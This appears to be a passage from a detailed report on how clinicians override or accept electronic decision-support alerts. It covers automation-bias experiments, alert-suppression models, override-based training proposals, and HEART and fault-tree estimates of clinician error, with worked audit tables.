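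Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the remaining scores may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and none for heart failure may treat only the pneumonia. If either explanation were right, we would also expect fewer false positives than among clinicians working alone, and there was no clear sign of that. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the study did not test the explanations directly.

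Familiarity with decision support may help. With scores withheld, the false-negative rate was 13 points above baseline among clinicians who had never used it in practice, but only 2 points above among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with the tools may not be the cause. Everyone completed the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have added to the later misses, though it would not explain differences between the two randomised groups.

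A response log would show none of these missed cases, because clinicians can't accept or override a prediction they never see. Suppose 100 patients need treatment for a condition whose score the software has withheld. At the rates in the experiment, clinicians would leave 42 untreated, compared with 31 if they had no software. If a hospital introduced such a filter, its alert precision would rise and its wrong acceptances would fall, but clinicians would undertreat as many patients as before. To detect this, the hospital would have to store the withheld predictions and find out what happened to those patients.

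### Trials that randomise whether an alert appears

Deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice during real care could harm patients, but hospitals can randomise whether a genuine alert appears. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) randomised alerts for 5,060 patients with acute kidney injury in four US hospitals. Each patient was taking at least one of three kinds of drug that might worsen the injury: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. For half of the patients, an alert prompted clinicians to consider stopping the drug.

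Within 24 hours, clinicians had stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% of the others. Someone with only the alert group's records might count 61 acceptances per 100 patients, but clinicians would have stopped a drug for about 56 of those 100 patients without the alert.

The difference of 5.2 points is also a net effect. If the alert never led clinicians to continue a drug they would otherwise have stopped, it changed the decision for 5.2% of patients. If it sometimes did, it could have caused them to stop a drug for more than 5.2% of patients, and for as many as 44.1%, by the same kind of arithmetic that limits errors in a log. Randomisation identifies the average effect but not this percentage, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the alert.

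The trial also does not establish which decisions were correct. International guidelines strongly recommend stopping the painkillers during acute kidney injury, advise doctors only to consider stopping the blood-pressure drugs, and do not address the stomach drugs. Yet only patients taking the stomach drugs clearly did better with the alert. Within 14 days, 27% of them had worsening injury, dialysis or death, compared with 31% without the alert. Wilson and colleagues estimated that stopping the drug accounted for only about 11% of that benefit. A doctor who continued the drug but ordered further tests might therefore have responded well, even though a log would record an override.

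Across all patients, 23.1% had one of these outcomes with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found less worsening of kidney injury with alerts but no reduction in deaths. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that one trial from 2021 found more deaths with alerts in non-teaching hospitals. An average effect near zero could mean that clinicians ignored the alert, or that following it helped some patients and harmed others.

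A trial of septic-shock alerts found almost no effect on treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that 39.0% of patients received early treatment in one condition and 38.9% in the other. Clinicians may have dismissed correct alerts, or they may already have been treating the patients who needed early treatment.

To judge individual responses, experts would have to assess the care in both groups, as Penda's graders did, and they would need a record of the original decision. In a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners, prescribers changed their orders after 83 of 243 alerts, but the record system did not keep the original orders. The researchers redesigned the system to save them, as *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes.

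### Whether laboratory error rates can calibrate a hospital log

An analyst might want to take error rates from an experiment and apply them to a hospital's alerts. The log offers a simple test of whether they fit. Let *w* be the share of correct alerts that clinicians wrongly override, *v* the share of incorrect alerts that they wrongly accept, and *q* the alert precision. Then:

override rate = *q* × *w* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *v*)

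In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, *w* was 8.3% and *v* was 64.3%. With those values, the override rate cannot exceed 35.7%, even if every alert is false. Doctors overrode 95.2% of alerts in Riyadh and 61.9% in Seoul, so they cannot have responded as the students did, however precise their alerts were.

If the clinicians in the Seoul chart reviews had erred at the students' rates, they would have wrongly overridden about two of the 28 relevant alerts and wrongly accepted about 228 of the 354 irrelevant ones. The reviewers found 15 wrong overrides and between 8 and 14 wrong acceptances. Their sample was not representative of the department, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

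The share of wrong advice probably explains much of it. About half of the students' alerts were false, although the researchers had described them as highly accurate. A third of the recommendations in the intensive-care simulation were unsafe, and about one in eight of the dermatology answers was wrong. Many hospital alerts are far less precise than the advice in these experiments. In two county emergency departments, only 7.6% of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were correct within a six-hour window, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Signal detection theory predicts that clinicians will override more alerts, both correct and false, when precision is low.

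The experiments may be biased in the opposite direction for very accurate software. Lyell and colleagues note that people are more prone to automation bias when automation rarely fails. Experiments need frequent software errors to have enough to count, and those errors may make participants more suspicious of the software than they would be at work.

Time pressure has had less consistent effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants reversed about 7% of their judgements after wrong advice, with or without a time limit, but their resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Interruptions did not increase automation bias among the students in Lyell's study, although the half-finished order stayed on the screen, which made the task easy to resume. The physicians in Festor's study had no time limit, whereas doctors in Singapore dismissed most catheter alerts in under three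 seconds.

In an experiment, no patient is at risk and participants know researchers are studying them. Higher stakes could make clinicians check advice more carefully, or make them reluctant to reject a warning that someone might later cite against them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Being observed probably encourages checking, yet the students followed most false alerts even after a reminder to check every alert.

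The best argument that the experimental results apply to hospitals is that wrong advice has misled students, radiologists and trained physicians in very different tasks, often without time pressure and sometimes after explicit warnings. It would be surprising if it did not also mislead hospital staff at work. Some field results are also roughly similar to experimental ones. Providers using TREWS apparently dismissed 29% of correct alerts and confirmed 25% of incorrect ones, compared with 36% and 35% in the dermatology study. But the dermatology rates cover only cases in which the physician first disagreed with the correct answer or the incorrect advice, and the TREWS rates depend on uncertain diagnoses.

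The argument against applying experimental results to hospitals is stronger for exact rates than for differences within an experiment. Exact rates change with the precision of the advice and the people receiving it, and the rates from the prescribing experiments do not match actual logs. Differences within an experiment, such as the extra missed cases after a deferral, are a better guide to which problems a hospital should look for than to how often those problems occur there.

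A hospital could get more relevant rates by testing its own clinicians on past alerts, with the usual mix of correct and false alerts and a realistic workload. If those rates did not reproduce the override rate in the hospital's log, the analyst should reject them. A match would be weaker evidence, because many combinations of *w* and *v* produce the same total, as in the invented ward.

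## Reading overrides as verdicts on the alert

Many hospitals and researchers take an override as evidence against the software. They reason that if a trained clinician who knows the patient rejects the advice, the advice was probably poor. On this reading, a 90% override rate suggests bad alerts rather than careless staff. Park and colleagues relied partly on this assumption when they chose the 20 alerts for their Seoul review, expecting frequently overridden alerts to be less clinically relevant. Hospitals make the same assumption when they switch off unpopular rules or train software to hide them.

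### Why most overrides may be right

The verdict reading is strongest when someone has measured the precision of the alerts and found it to be low. Wrong overrides cannot outnumber correct alerts. With *q* as the alert precision and *r* as the override rate, it follows that:

share of overrides that are wrong ≤ *q* ÷ *r*

The invented ward had 100 correct alerts and 900 overrides. Even if clinicians overrode every correct alert, only 11% of the overrides would be wrong, so anyone who assumed that an override meant bad advice would be right at least 89% of the time. Measured precision is often as low as this ward's, as it was in the Seoul sample and for Epic's first sepsis model at two county emergency departments.

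However, this confidence comes from the alerts' low precision, and the override itself may add no information. If clinicians in the ward override at random, 90% of the alerts they override are incorrect, but so are 90% of the alerts they accept. The reading can also misjudge many of the relevant alerts even when it is right about most overrides. In Seoul, it would be right for 340 of 355 overrides, but it would count 15 of the 28 relevant alerts as incorrect.

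Reading overrides as verdicts on the alert works less well where a hospital has already removed weak alerts. Slight and colleagues studied practices that had done this, and nearly a third of the overrides they sampled were inappropriate.

Clinicians' expertise is another reason to trust their overrides, since they can examine the patient and may know things that the chart omits. But an expert's override is evidence against the advice only if the advice was the reason for it. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a Vanderbilt team using explainable AI to study dismissals found some that were "due to downstream issues beyond the alerts themselves".

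### Broken rules and irritated comments

Software faults are the most concrete support for reading overrides as verdicts on the alert. In a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues, 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction of decision support in the previous year. Thomas and colleagues cite the survey to show how hospitals find these faults, with figures of 83% for user reports but only 21% for reviews of performance reports.

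Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, tested whether the comments clinicians type when they override an alert could reveal such faults. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, 282 rules produced alerts between May 2015 and March 2017, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. The researchers found 62 broken rules, meaning rules that had fired at least once against their own stated logic, and another 13 that overlooked important information in the chart. Together, these 75 rules were 27% of all the rules that had fired.

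One faulty rule warned clinicians when a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. One clinician typed, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". After the hospital repaired the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week, so the fault had probably caused roughly half of them. Counting every override of this rule as a human error would blame clinicians for the software's mistake. It would also be a mistake to treat every override as a verdict that the alert was wrong, because about half the alerts continued after the repair.

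Angry comments don't show how common a fault is. A rule reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system, even when the patient only used it as eye drops. One clinician replied in capital letters with many exclamation marks. Excluding eye drops from the rule did not significantly reduce the number of alerts.

Aaron and colleagues also ranked the 120 rules in three ways to see which would put faulty ones near the top:

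| Ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained text classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

A random ranking would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20 and have an AUC of 0.5. The content of clinicians' comments was therefore informative, but their frequency was not. However, the reviewer used the same comments to decide which faults to investigate, so the rankings may partly predict which rules the reviewer investigated. The 27% figure is a minimum because rules with few comments went unexamined.

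The method also needs clinicians to write something useful, which doctors rarely did at the two Riyadh hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. *Why do users override alerts?* describes a newer approach at Vanderbilt, where researchers used a large language model to summarise 3,919 comments about eight alerts. They first had to remove entries that were just a single character or "ok", or that looked like passwords.

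A sudden change in overrides can point to a problem even if nobody comments. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found three alerts whose overrides rose sharply during the first half of 2023. The three did not stand out by override rate, which averaged 95.3% for them and 95.0% for the other eight most overridden alerts. One of the three warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Its overrides jumped in April, mostly at one site, but a technical group found no error in its logic and no change to the software.

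The rise came at about the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. The alert had originally helped infection-control administrators survey patients, and the clinic later extended it to bedside staff. Nurses there felt that it was outside their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to the administrators alone. A nurse might have had good reason to leave even a real mismatch to someone else. An analyst looking for human error would need to know whether anyone corrected the patient's precautions, which the nurse's override does not show.

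Overrides also cannot show when a rule fails to trigger an alert. Thomas and colleagues describe software that checks each new drug against those the patient already takes, but not against other drugs in the same order. A doctor who orders two incompatible drugs together would get no warning, so no override would be recorded.

### The nuisance-alert rate at Veterans Affairs

The MIT team's study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows how easily an override rate can be treated as a false-alarm rate. The team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method for mapping who controls what in a system and what feedback they receive, then identifying how taking or omitting each action could cause harm. The control diagram in the slides includes feedback labeled "Ignored rule statistics (false positives)" from the alert software to the health IT team.

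A later slide gives the department's "nuisance alert rate" as about 85–92% and its "true alert rate" as about 8–15%. Thomas and colleagues define a nuisance alert as one that is false, or that detects a real condition needing no intervention to prevent harm. The slide gives no method for measuring either rate. The nuisance range matches the department's two override rates, 85.1% and 92%, and according to the slides, no group monitors the false-alert rate. The team therefore seems likely to have relabelled the override rates.

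The slides also suggest that a nuisance rate above roughly 10–30% is often worse than disabling all alerts, and by that standard the department would do better to switch the system off.

If the team treats each override as a false positive, it assumes that clinicians never override a true alert. The override rate would also match the share of alerts that are false if wrong overrides and wrong acceptances were equally common, because they would cancel out. The override totals support neither assumption. The 92% figure also includes clicks on "OK", so a clinician who reads a useful message and closes it adds to the supposed nuisance rate.

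Even a small departure from the assumption can hide many errors. Suppose clinicians override 920 of 1,000 alerts, including 60 true ones, and accept 80, including ten nuisance alerts. The nuisance rate is 87%, close to the 92% override rate, but clinicians overrode 46% of the 130 true alerts.

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025), two of the MIT team's own hazard scenarios show how this could happen. In one, a clinician gives a treatment that interacts dangerously with the patient's condition because the serious warning looks the same as trivial ones. In the other, a clinician who has seen too many incorrect alerts no longer trusts the system and fails to order a test the patient needs. Both cases would appear in the "false positives" feedback.

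The report also lists suppressing an alert as unsafe when a clinician has overridden it once but it should fire again. The team's recommendations are more careful than its label. In the slides, the team advises asking clinicians why they ignored a rule before deciding whether to fix or remove it.

### Models that hide the alerts clinicians dismiss

Some developers train software to predict which alerts clinicians will dismiss, so that a hospital can stop showing them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. Their best model, a neural network, predicted with an AUC of 0.94 whether the physician would accept or reject the alert. They propose that when the model predicts a rejection, the software should show a passive alert or none, and email the physician a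 weekly summary.

The model's inputs included the drug, the diagnosis, the department and the physician's identity. Two physicians could therefore prescribe the same drug to similar patients and only one of them would see a warning. The model's sensitivity was 87%. If that refers to accepted alerts, as the proposal implies, the software would withhold about 13% of the alerts that physicians would have accepted.

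Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, used such a model at NYU Langone Health for alerts reminding clinicians to offer eligible patients the shingles vaccine. In December 2018, clinicians ordered the vaccine after only 6.43% of these alerts, which the researchers took as a sign that clinicians considered most of them inappropriate. The researchers trained the model on two years of clicks and orders, and its inputs included how often each clinician had responded before. When they tested it on past visits, clinicians had ignored 99.77% of the alerts it ranked in the lower half.

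The hospital then switched the model on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. When on, the model hid 43.67% of potential alerts. Clinicians ordered an average of 326.3 vaccines a week with the model on and 331.3 with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that a hospital can remove many interruptions with little immediate effect on orders, although three weeks in each condition could be too few to detect a modest drop in orders.

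The hidden alerts may still have been right. Clinicians had ignored nearly all alerts of that kind, so hiding them could hardly reduce orders, whether or not the patients needed the vaccine. Clinicians' response rates ranged from 0% to 92%, and a model given this history can learn to withhold reminders from the clinicians who most often ignore them. Chen and colleagues note that they could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden alerts.

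The circularity is clearest when a rule is always correct. Every override is an error, so a model that predicts overrides is predicting human error, and a hospital that uses it to decide which alerts to hide will hide them where errors are most likely. Suppose clinicians habitually dismiss 95% of these alerts, as the evidence on habit suggests they might. A model that predicts a dismissal every time will be right 95% of the time. If the hospital follows it, the alert disappears, the override rate falls and clinicians have no further chance to prove the model wrong. To justify hiding an alert, developers need to predict whether its advice is wrong, and a model cannot learn that from clicks alone.

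### Overrides as training data for clinical AI

In April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, proposed using overrides to train the AI that gives the advice. Developers already train language models on human feedback by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has expressed a similar preference, with the advantage that the patient's outcome may later show who was right. They divide overrides into five types:

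| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What developers should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something missing from the record, such as skipped doses | The information the system holds about patients |
| Judgement | The clinician disagrees on the same facts | The estimated value of the recommendation |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing |
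| Protocol | A local rule requires something else | The information the system holds about local rules |
| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

Context and judgement overrides are evidence against the advice, but clinicians can make the other three types even when the advice is good. The log doesn't record the type, so developers would have to infer it from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, colleagues' responses and any selected reason.

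The proposal also gives more weight to skilled clinicians. Let *R* be the value of an action for the patient, taking the payment arrangements into account, and κ the clinician's skill in that area, from 0 to 1. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation is:

P(prefers alternative) = σ(β × [*R*(alternative) − *R*(recommendation)]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A skilled clinician has a larger β and is more likely to choose the better action, so their choice is stronger evidence of which action is better.

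Singh and colleagues want to prevent what they call suppression bias, in which a system stops giving advice that is correct but difficult to follow. In their example, a system recommends that primary care clinicians start a heart-failure drug. Of 50 clinicians, 35 lack confidence with the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. If the system counted every response equally, it would rate referral as better and stop recommending the drug.

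Weighting helps only if the difference in weight is large enough to offset the difference in numbers. Suppose the 35 who override have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.8. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, their weights are 0.3 and 0.9, and the acceptances outweigh the overrides by 13.5 to 10.5 in a weighted count. If β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0.5, the weights are 1.1 and 1.4, and the overrides outweigh the acceptances by 38.5 to 21.

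Skill is also hard to estimate independently. The system would rate clinicians as more capable when its model of good care predicts their choices well, and then learn more from them. Singh and colleagues recognise that this could entrench a shared mistake, so they would reject any model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. They also accept that this check needs careful causal analysis, since sicker patients may receive different care. They still read experts' overrides as verdicts on the alert. In one illustration, experienced doctors override the heart-failure recommendation 15% of the time, and the researchers infer that it is correct in about 85% of cases, which again assumes that the doctors make no errors or that their errors cancel out.

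Weighting cannot correct a recommendation that the system no longer makes. Singh and colleagues warn that override rates could then be low and the model could appear to work well while some patients miss care they need. They suggest occasionally showing low-ranked recommendations and comparing the system's advice with clinical guidelines.

*Learning from Disagreement* presents a framework but does not test whether it improves advice or care. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way. They work for Altitude, and the framework emerged from a live deployment at the company.

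### One alert that fits both readings

A hypothetical alert appears when a doctor renews a blood-pressure drug for a patient who has had no potassium test in the past year. Doctors override 60% of these alerts until March, when the rate jumps to 95%. After that, most dismissals take less than three seconds, and the few comments doctors leave are variations on "stop this".

One explanation is that the hospital introduced several other alerts in March and doctors began dismissing all of them unread, which would make the overrides errors. Another is that the laboratory renamed its potassium test that month, so the software can't find recent results and warns about patients who have already had the test. The overrides would then be verdicts on the alert. Both explanations fit the jump, the speed and the irritation. In either case, a model trained on the log would learn to hide the alert.

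To tell these explanations apart, staff could take a random sample of 200 overridden alerts and check the laboratory's own records for a potassium test in the year before each alert. If 190 of the patients had a recent test, the rule is broken and nearly all of the overrides were right. If only ten did, the alert was accurate, and doctors probably skipped a test that most of the others needed. A reviewer would still have to check for exceptions, such as patients receiving only comfort care. If the hospital had already hidden the alert, there would be no overrides to sample.

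## Using log figures in a human reliability analysis

Checking a sample of overrides against laboratory records can show whether an alert rule is broken, but a risk analyst usually needs the probability that a clinician fails at one step in a chain of events leading to harm. Alert logs can help estimate that probability, though the override rate is rarely the right number.

### How HEART builds an error probability

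Jerry Williams proposed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in 1985, and analysts now use it in industries from nuclear power to healthcare. The method has nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, as Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, explain. The analyst chooses the closest type, then picks the conditions that make errors more likely from a list of 38. Each condition has a multiplier, *M*, the most by which it could raise the error probability. The analyst judges how much of that effect applies, as a proportion *A* between 0 and 1, and multiplies:

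error probability = nominal probability × [(*M*₁ − 1) × *A*₁ + 1] × [(*M*₂ − 1) × *A*₂ + 1] × …

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how often a doctor on a busy ward at 3 a.m. overrides a correct drug warning. HEART's original table gives an error probability of 0.02 for a routine, highly practised, rapid task. Bell and Williams recommend maximum multipliers of 2.4 for time of day and 4 for distraction. If the first applies in full and the second at half strength, the estimate is 0.02 × 2.4 × 2.5, or 12%. But answering an alert could also be classed as a fairly simple task done with scant attention, for which the table gives 0.09. The same multipliers then give an estimate of 54%.

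A hospital example is just as sensitive to such choices. Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the impact of label design*, asked eight experienced nurses to assess an intravenous drug task in a simulated neonatal unit. The nurses chose a task type with a nominal probability of 0.002 and rated these conditions:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Resulting factor |
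|---|---|---|---|
| Little time to detect and correct errors | 11 | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Distraction | 4 | 0.90 | 3.7 |
| Label design that does not match how nurses think | 8 | 0.80 | 6.6 |

The product is 1.33, which is impossible for a probability, so HEART's rules cap it at 1. When the researchers classed the label's fault as inconsistency, which has a multiplier of 3, the result was 0.57. By either result, nurses would get a routine task wrong more than half the time. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues caution that their simulated scenario cannot predict how often errors happen in practice.

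The multipliers are based on fairly limited evidence. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources and found only 180 papers that met their criteria, which included usable error data and at least ten people in each condition. They then used expert judgement to estimate the worst case for each condition. A hospital with millions of logged responses would seem able to produce better estimates.

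### What a log can supply

A log is most useful for counting opportunities for error, the denominator of a human error probability, but the analyst has to count decisions rather than messages. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) studied infusion pumps that compare the dose a nurse programs with limits set by the hospital. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of the neonatal unit's alerts, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. Treating those 415 alerts as independent opportunities would make any estimate look far more certain than it is.

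The logs from those pumps also come close to giving an error probability. Nurses must cancel any dose above a "hard" limit, and the pumps recorded 160 attempts to exceed one over three years. The researchers reviewed 20 of these and found that 15 were real discrepancies, while the other five could be nurses running the pump fast to fill the tubing. If the same proportion holds for all 160, there were about 120 errors in roughly 322,000 infusion starts that used the dose-checking software, or about four per 10,000. The true rate per opportunity is probably higher, because only 60% of the drugs and fluids in the software had a hard limit. The calculation also leaves out wrong doses below the limit. It works as well as it does because few doses above a hard limit are intentional, which is not true of the orders that trigger most alerts clinicians can override.

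A trend in override rates is a reason to investigate. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026) proposes that hospitals set control limits for override rates in advance and review the system when a rate crosses them. The trend alone should not change an error probability. In Melton's study, for example, nurses overrode 71.4% of pump alerts in 2014 and 76.4% in 2016, but the share of infusion starts that triggered an alert also rose, from 2.8% to 4.9%, and the hospital updated its dose limits several times a year.

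If someone has measured alert precision, the override and acceptance totals also give upper and lower limits on the number of errors. These limits can at least rule out an implausible HEART estimate.

An analyst who obtains an error rate from real work should not enter it as HEART's nominal probability and then apply the full multipliers. The measured rate already includes the effects of the hospital's usual distractions and night shifts, so this would count them twice.

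### How published risk models have estimated alert bypass

*Using Risk Models to Improve Safety with Dispensing High-Alert Medications* (Cohen, Smetzer and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of alert bypass in a quantified risk model. Working with two US pharmacy chains in 2007 and 2008, the team built ten fault trees, diagrams that combine the probabilities of separate failures to estimate how often a dangerous error reaches a patient. For methotrexate, insulin and the blood thinner warfarin, they assumed that staff bypass 30% of warnings about duplicate treatment.

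Six pharmacists and three technicians agreed on that 30% from their own experience, not from a log. The researchers used company data to check how often certain activities occurred, such as technicians entering prescriptions, but not how often staff bypassed alerts. They then interviewed 11 other pharmacists, who gave their own estimates before hearing the team's, and adjusted two of the model's 52 rates for risky behaviour as a result. They argued that few healthcare workers have real data on intermediate failures and that reporting systems miss many of these failures. The interviews show that pharmacists had similar impressions of the rates, but they could all be mistaken.

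The model's structure is better than its data, because it separates bypassing an alert from failing to spot the error after reading it. The team estimated that staff who evaluate a duplicate-treatment alert catch 80% of methotrexate prescriptions with wrongly daily directions, but only 10% of mix-ups between insulins. The chance that the alert fails to stop the error is therefore:

- methotrexate: 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%
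- insulin: 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 93%

Published override rates for duplicate-drug warnings range from 28.6% to 94.7%. If the override rate were 95%, the methotrexate figure would more than double to 96%, while the insulin figure would rise only to 99.5%. A more accurate override rate would therefore greatly improve the methotrexate estimate but barely affect the insulin estimate.

A fault tree requires the bypass rate for prescriptions that contain the error being modelled. Even a perfect count of bypassed alerts could give the wrong rate, because it would include harmless alerts as well as dangerous ones. Staff may bypass most warnings about duplicate prescriptions because they recognise a patient who needs two strengths of warfarin, yet stop at a strange methotrexate prescription.

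Other analyses also rely on judgement. In *A comprehensive method for the quantification of medication error probability*, Ghasemi, Babamiri and Pashootan (2022) weighted and rated 17 factors to estimate error probabilities in an emergency department. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022) had seven pharmacists rate the likelihood of 88 possible errors as low, medium or high.

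### An audit of both responses

A hospital can estimate the missing probabilities by reviewing random samples of overrides and acceptances. Suppose a hospital logs 10,000 alerts, of which clinicians override 9,000 and accept 1,000. Reviewers examine 300 of each and find that 15 of the overrides and 90 of the acceptances were wrong.

The next step is to scale each sample up to its own total. If 5% of the sampled overrides were wrong, about 450 of the 9,000 were. If 30% of the sampled acceptances were wrong, about 300 of the 1,000 were. Subtraction fills the other cells:

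| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 700 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Advice incorrect | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

At least four error rates follow from this one table, and they differ more than tenfold:

| Rate | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong overrides among overrides | 450 ÷ 9,000 | 5% | 3.1% to 8.1% | If a clinician overrode an alert, how likely is it that the advice was right? |
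| All errors among responses | 750 ÷ 10,000 | 7.5% | 5.7% to 10.3% | How often do clinicians respond wrongly to an alert of any kind? |
| Correct alerts missed | 450 ÷ 1,150 | 39% | 28% to 51% | If the software correctly warns of a danger, how likely is the clinician to reject the warning? |
| Wrong alerts followed | 300 ÷ 8,850 | 3.4% | 2.9% to 4.0% | If the software gives wrong advice, how likely is the clinician to follow it? |

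In a fault tree for a patient who receives a dangerous drug despite a warning, the clinician's failure rate is the 39%. Using the 5% would understate that rate almost eightfold, and using the 90% override rate would more than double it. For a patient who loses a useful drug because of a false alarm, the relevant figure is 3.4%. That probability is low, but with 8,850 false alarms it still results in 300 errors. The 5% is useful for planning a review, since it is the share of overrides that reviewers can expect to find were wrong.

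The weighting corrects for the heavy oversampling of acceptances. Reviewers found 225 correct alerts among the 600 cases they reviewed, and clinicians had overridden only 15 of them. Without the weighting, an analyst would report that clinicians miss 7% of correct alerts instead of 39%.

The 39% is also the least certain of the four rates because it depends heavily on 15 verdicts. The estimate would be 30% if reviewers had found ten wrong overrides and 46% if they had found 20. Reviewers can easily disagree about five cases in 300, and the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistaken verdicts. The intervals also assume independent cases, so they would be too narrow if many alerts came from the same patient or clinician.

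Reviewing more overrides would narrow the interval for missed correct alerts a little. If the hospital reviewed 500 overrides and 100 acceptances and found the same proportions, that interval would run from 30% to 49%. The interval for wrong alerts followed would widen, because that estimate depends mostly on the acceptances. The hospital therefore has to decide which hazard matters more before it draws the sample.

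### Why differences between shifts can mislead

If clinicians override more alerts at night, an analyst might be able to use the ratio of the night override rate to the day rate as a HEART multiplier, even though neither rate is an error probability. This works only if the alerts and patients are similar on both shifts.

The following invented figures show how the comparison can fail:

| Shift | Correct alerts per 1,000 | Correct alerts overridden | Incorrect alerts accepted | Override rate |
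|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 200 | 30% | 10% | 78% |
| Night, with less precise alerts | 50 | 30% | 10% | 87% |
| Night, with worse decisions | 200 | 50% | 15% | 78% |

On the first night shift, clinicians handle correct and incorrect alerts as well as they do by day, but the override rate rises because more of the alerts are wrong. On the second, they override far more correct alerts but also accept more incorrect ones, so the override rate stays the same. An override rate also cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 78% can rise by a factor of at most 1.28 and could never reflect a multiplier of 2.4.

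A change in the mix of patients can also make it look as if doctors are behaving differently. In the Seoul emergency department that Yoo and colleagues studied, override rates varied with the patient's complaint. If lacerations were more common at night, the night rate would rise even if doctors treated each complaint the same way at all hours.

Alert counts need the same care because they depend partly on workload. Melton and colleagues found that about 40% of pump alerts came on the evening shift and 28% at night, but the share of infusion starts that triggered an alert was nearly the same, at 4.2% in the evening and 4.3% at night. The evening shift had more alerts because it had more infusion starts, so the higher count is not evidence that evening nurses make more programming mistakes.

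The person named in a log entry may not have made the decision. On one English ward in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, consultants made the prescribing decisions during ward rounds and junior doctors typed them in. Prescribers on the study's three wards also overrode more alerts during rounds than at other times. An analyst using that ward's log to compare juniors with consultants would attribute some of the consultants' decisions to the juniors.

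Some logs contain few alerts from the hours when people are least reliable. Bell and Williams put the peak of human reliability at about 4 p.m. and the low point at about 3 a.m., but in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, 97% of alerts appeared between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. TREWS researchers found a higher dismissal rate between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m., but that period includes both the peak and the low point, so the rate cannot be used to test the multiplier either.

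A hospital could audit each shift separately, although this is expensive. If it reviewed 600 responses per shift and found miss rates near 39%, the ratio of two shifts' miss rates would still be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

### When the software and the clinician fail together

Risk models often treat the clinician as a second check on the software. If the software fails in 7.5% of cases and the clinician in 9.5%, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both fail in 0.7%. This is right only if the clinician is no more likely to fail when the software does. The correct formula is:

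probability that both fail = probability that the software fails × probability that the clinician fails when the software has failed

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) uses an invented audit of 1,000 cases to show how a clinician's errors can be correlated with a language model's. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Multiplying their overall error rates, as if the errors were independent, predicts about seven shared errors, less than half of the 15 in the audit. The clinician is wrong in 20% of the cases where the model is wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases.

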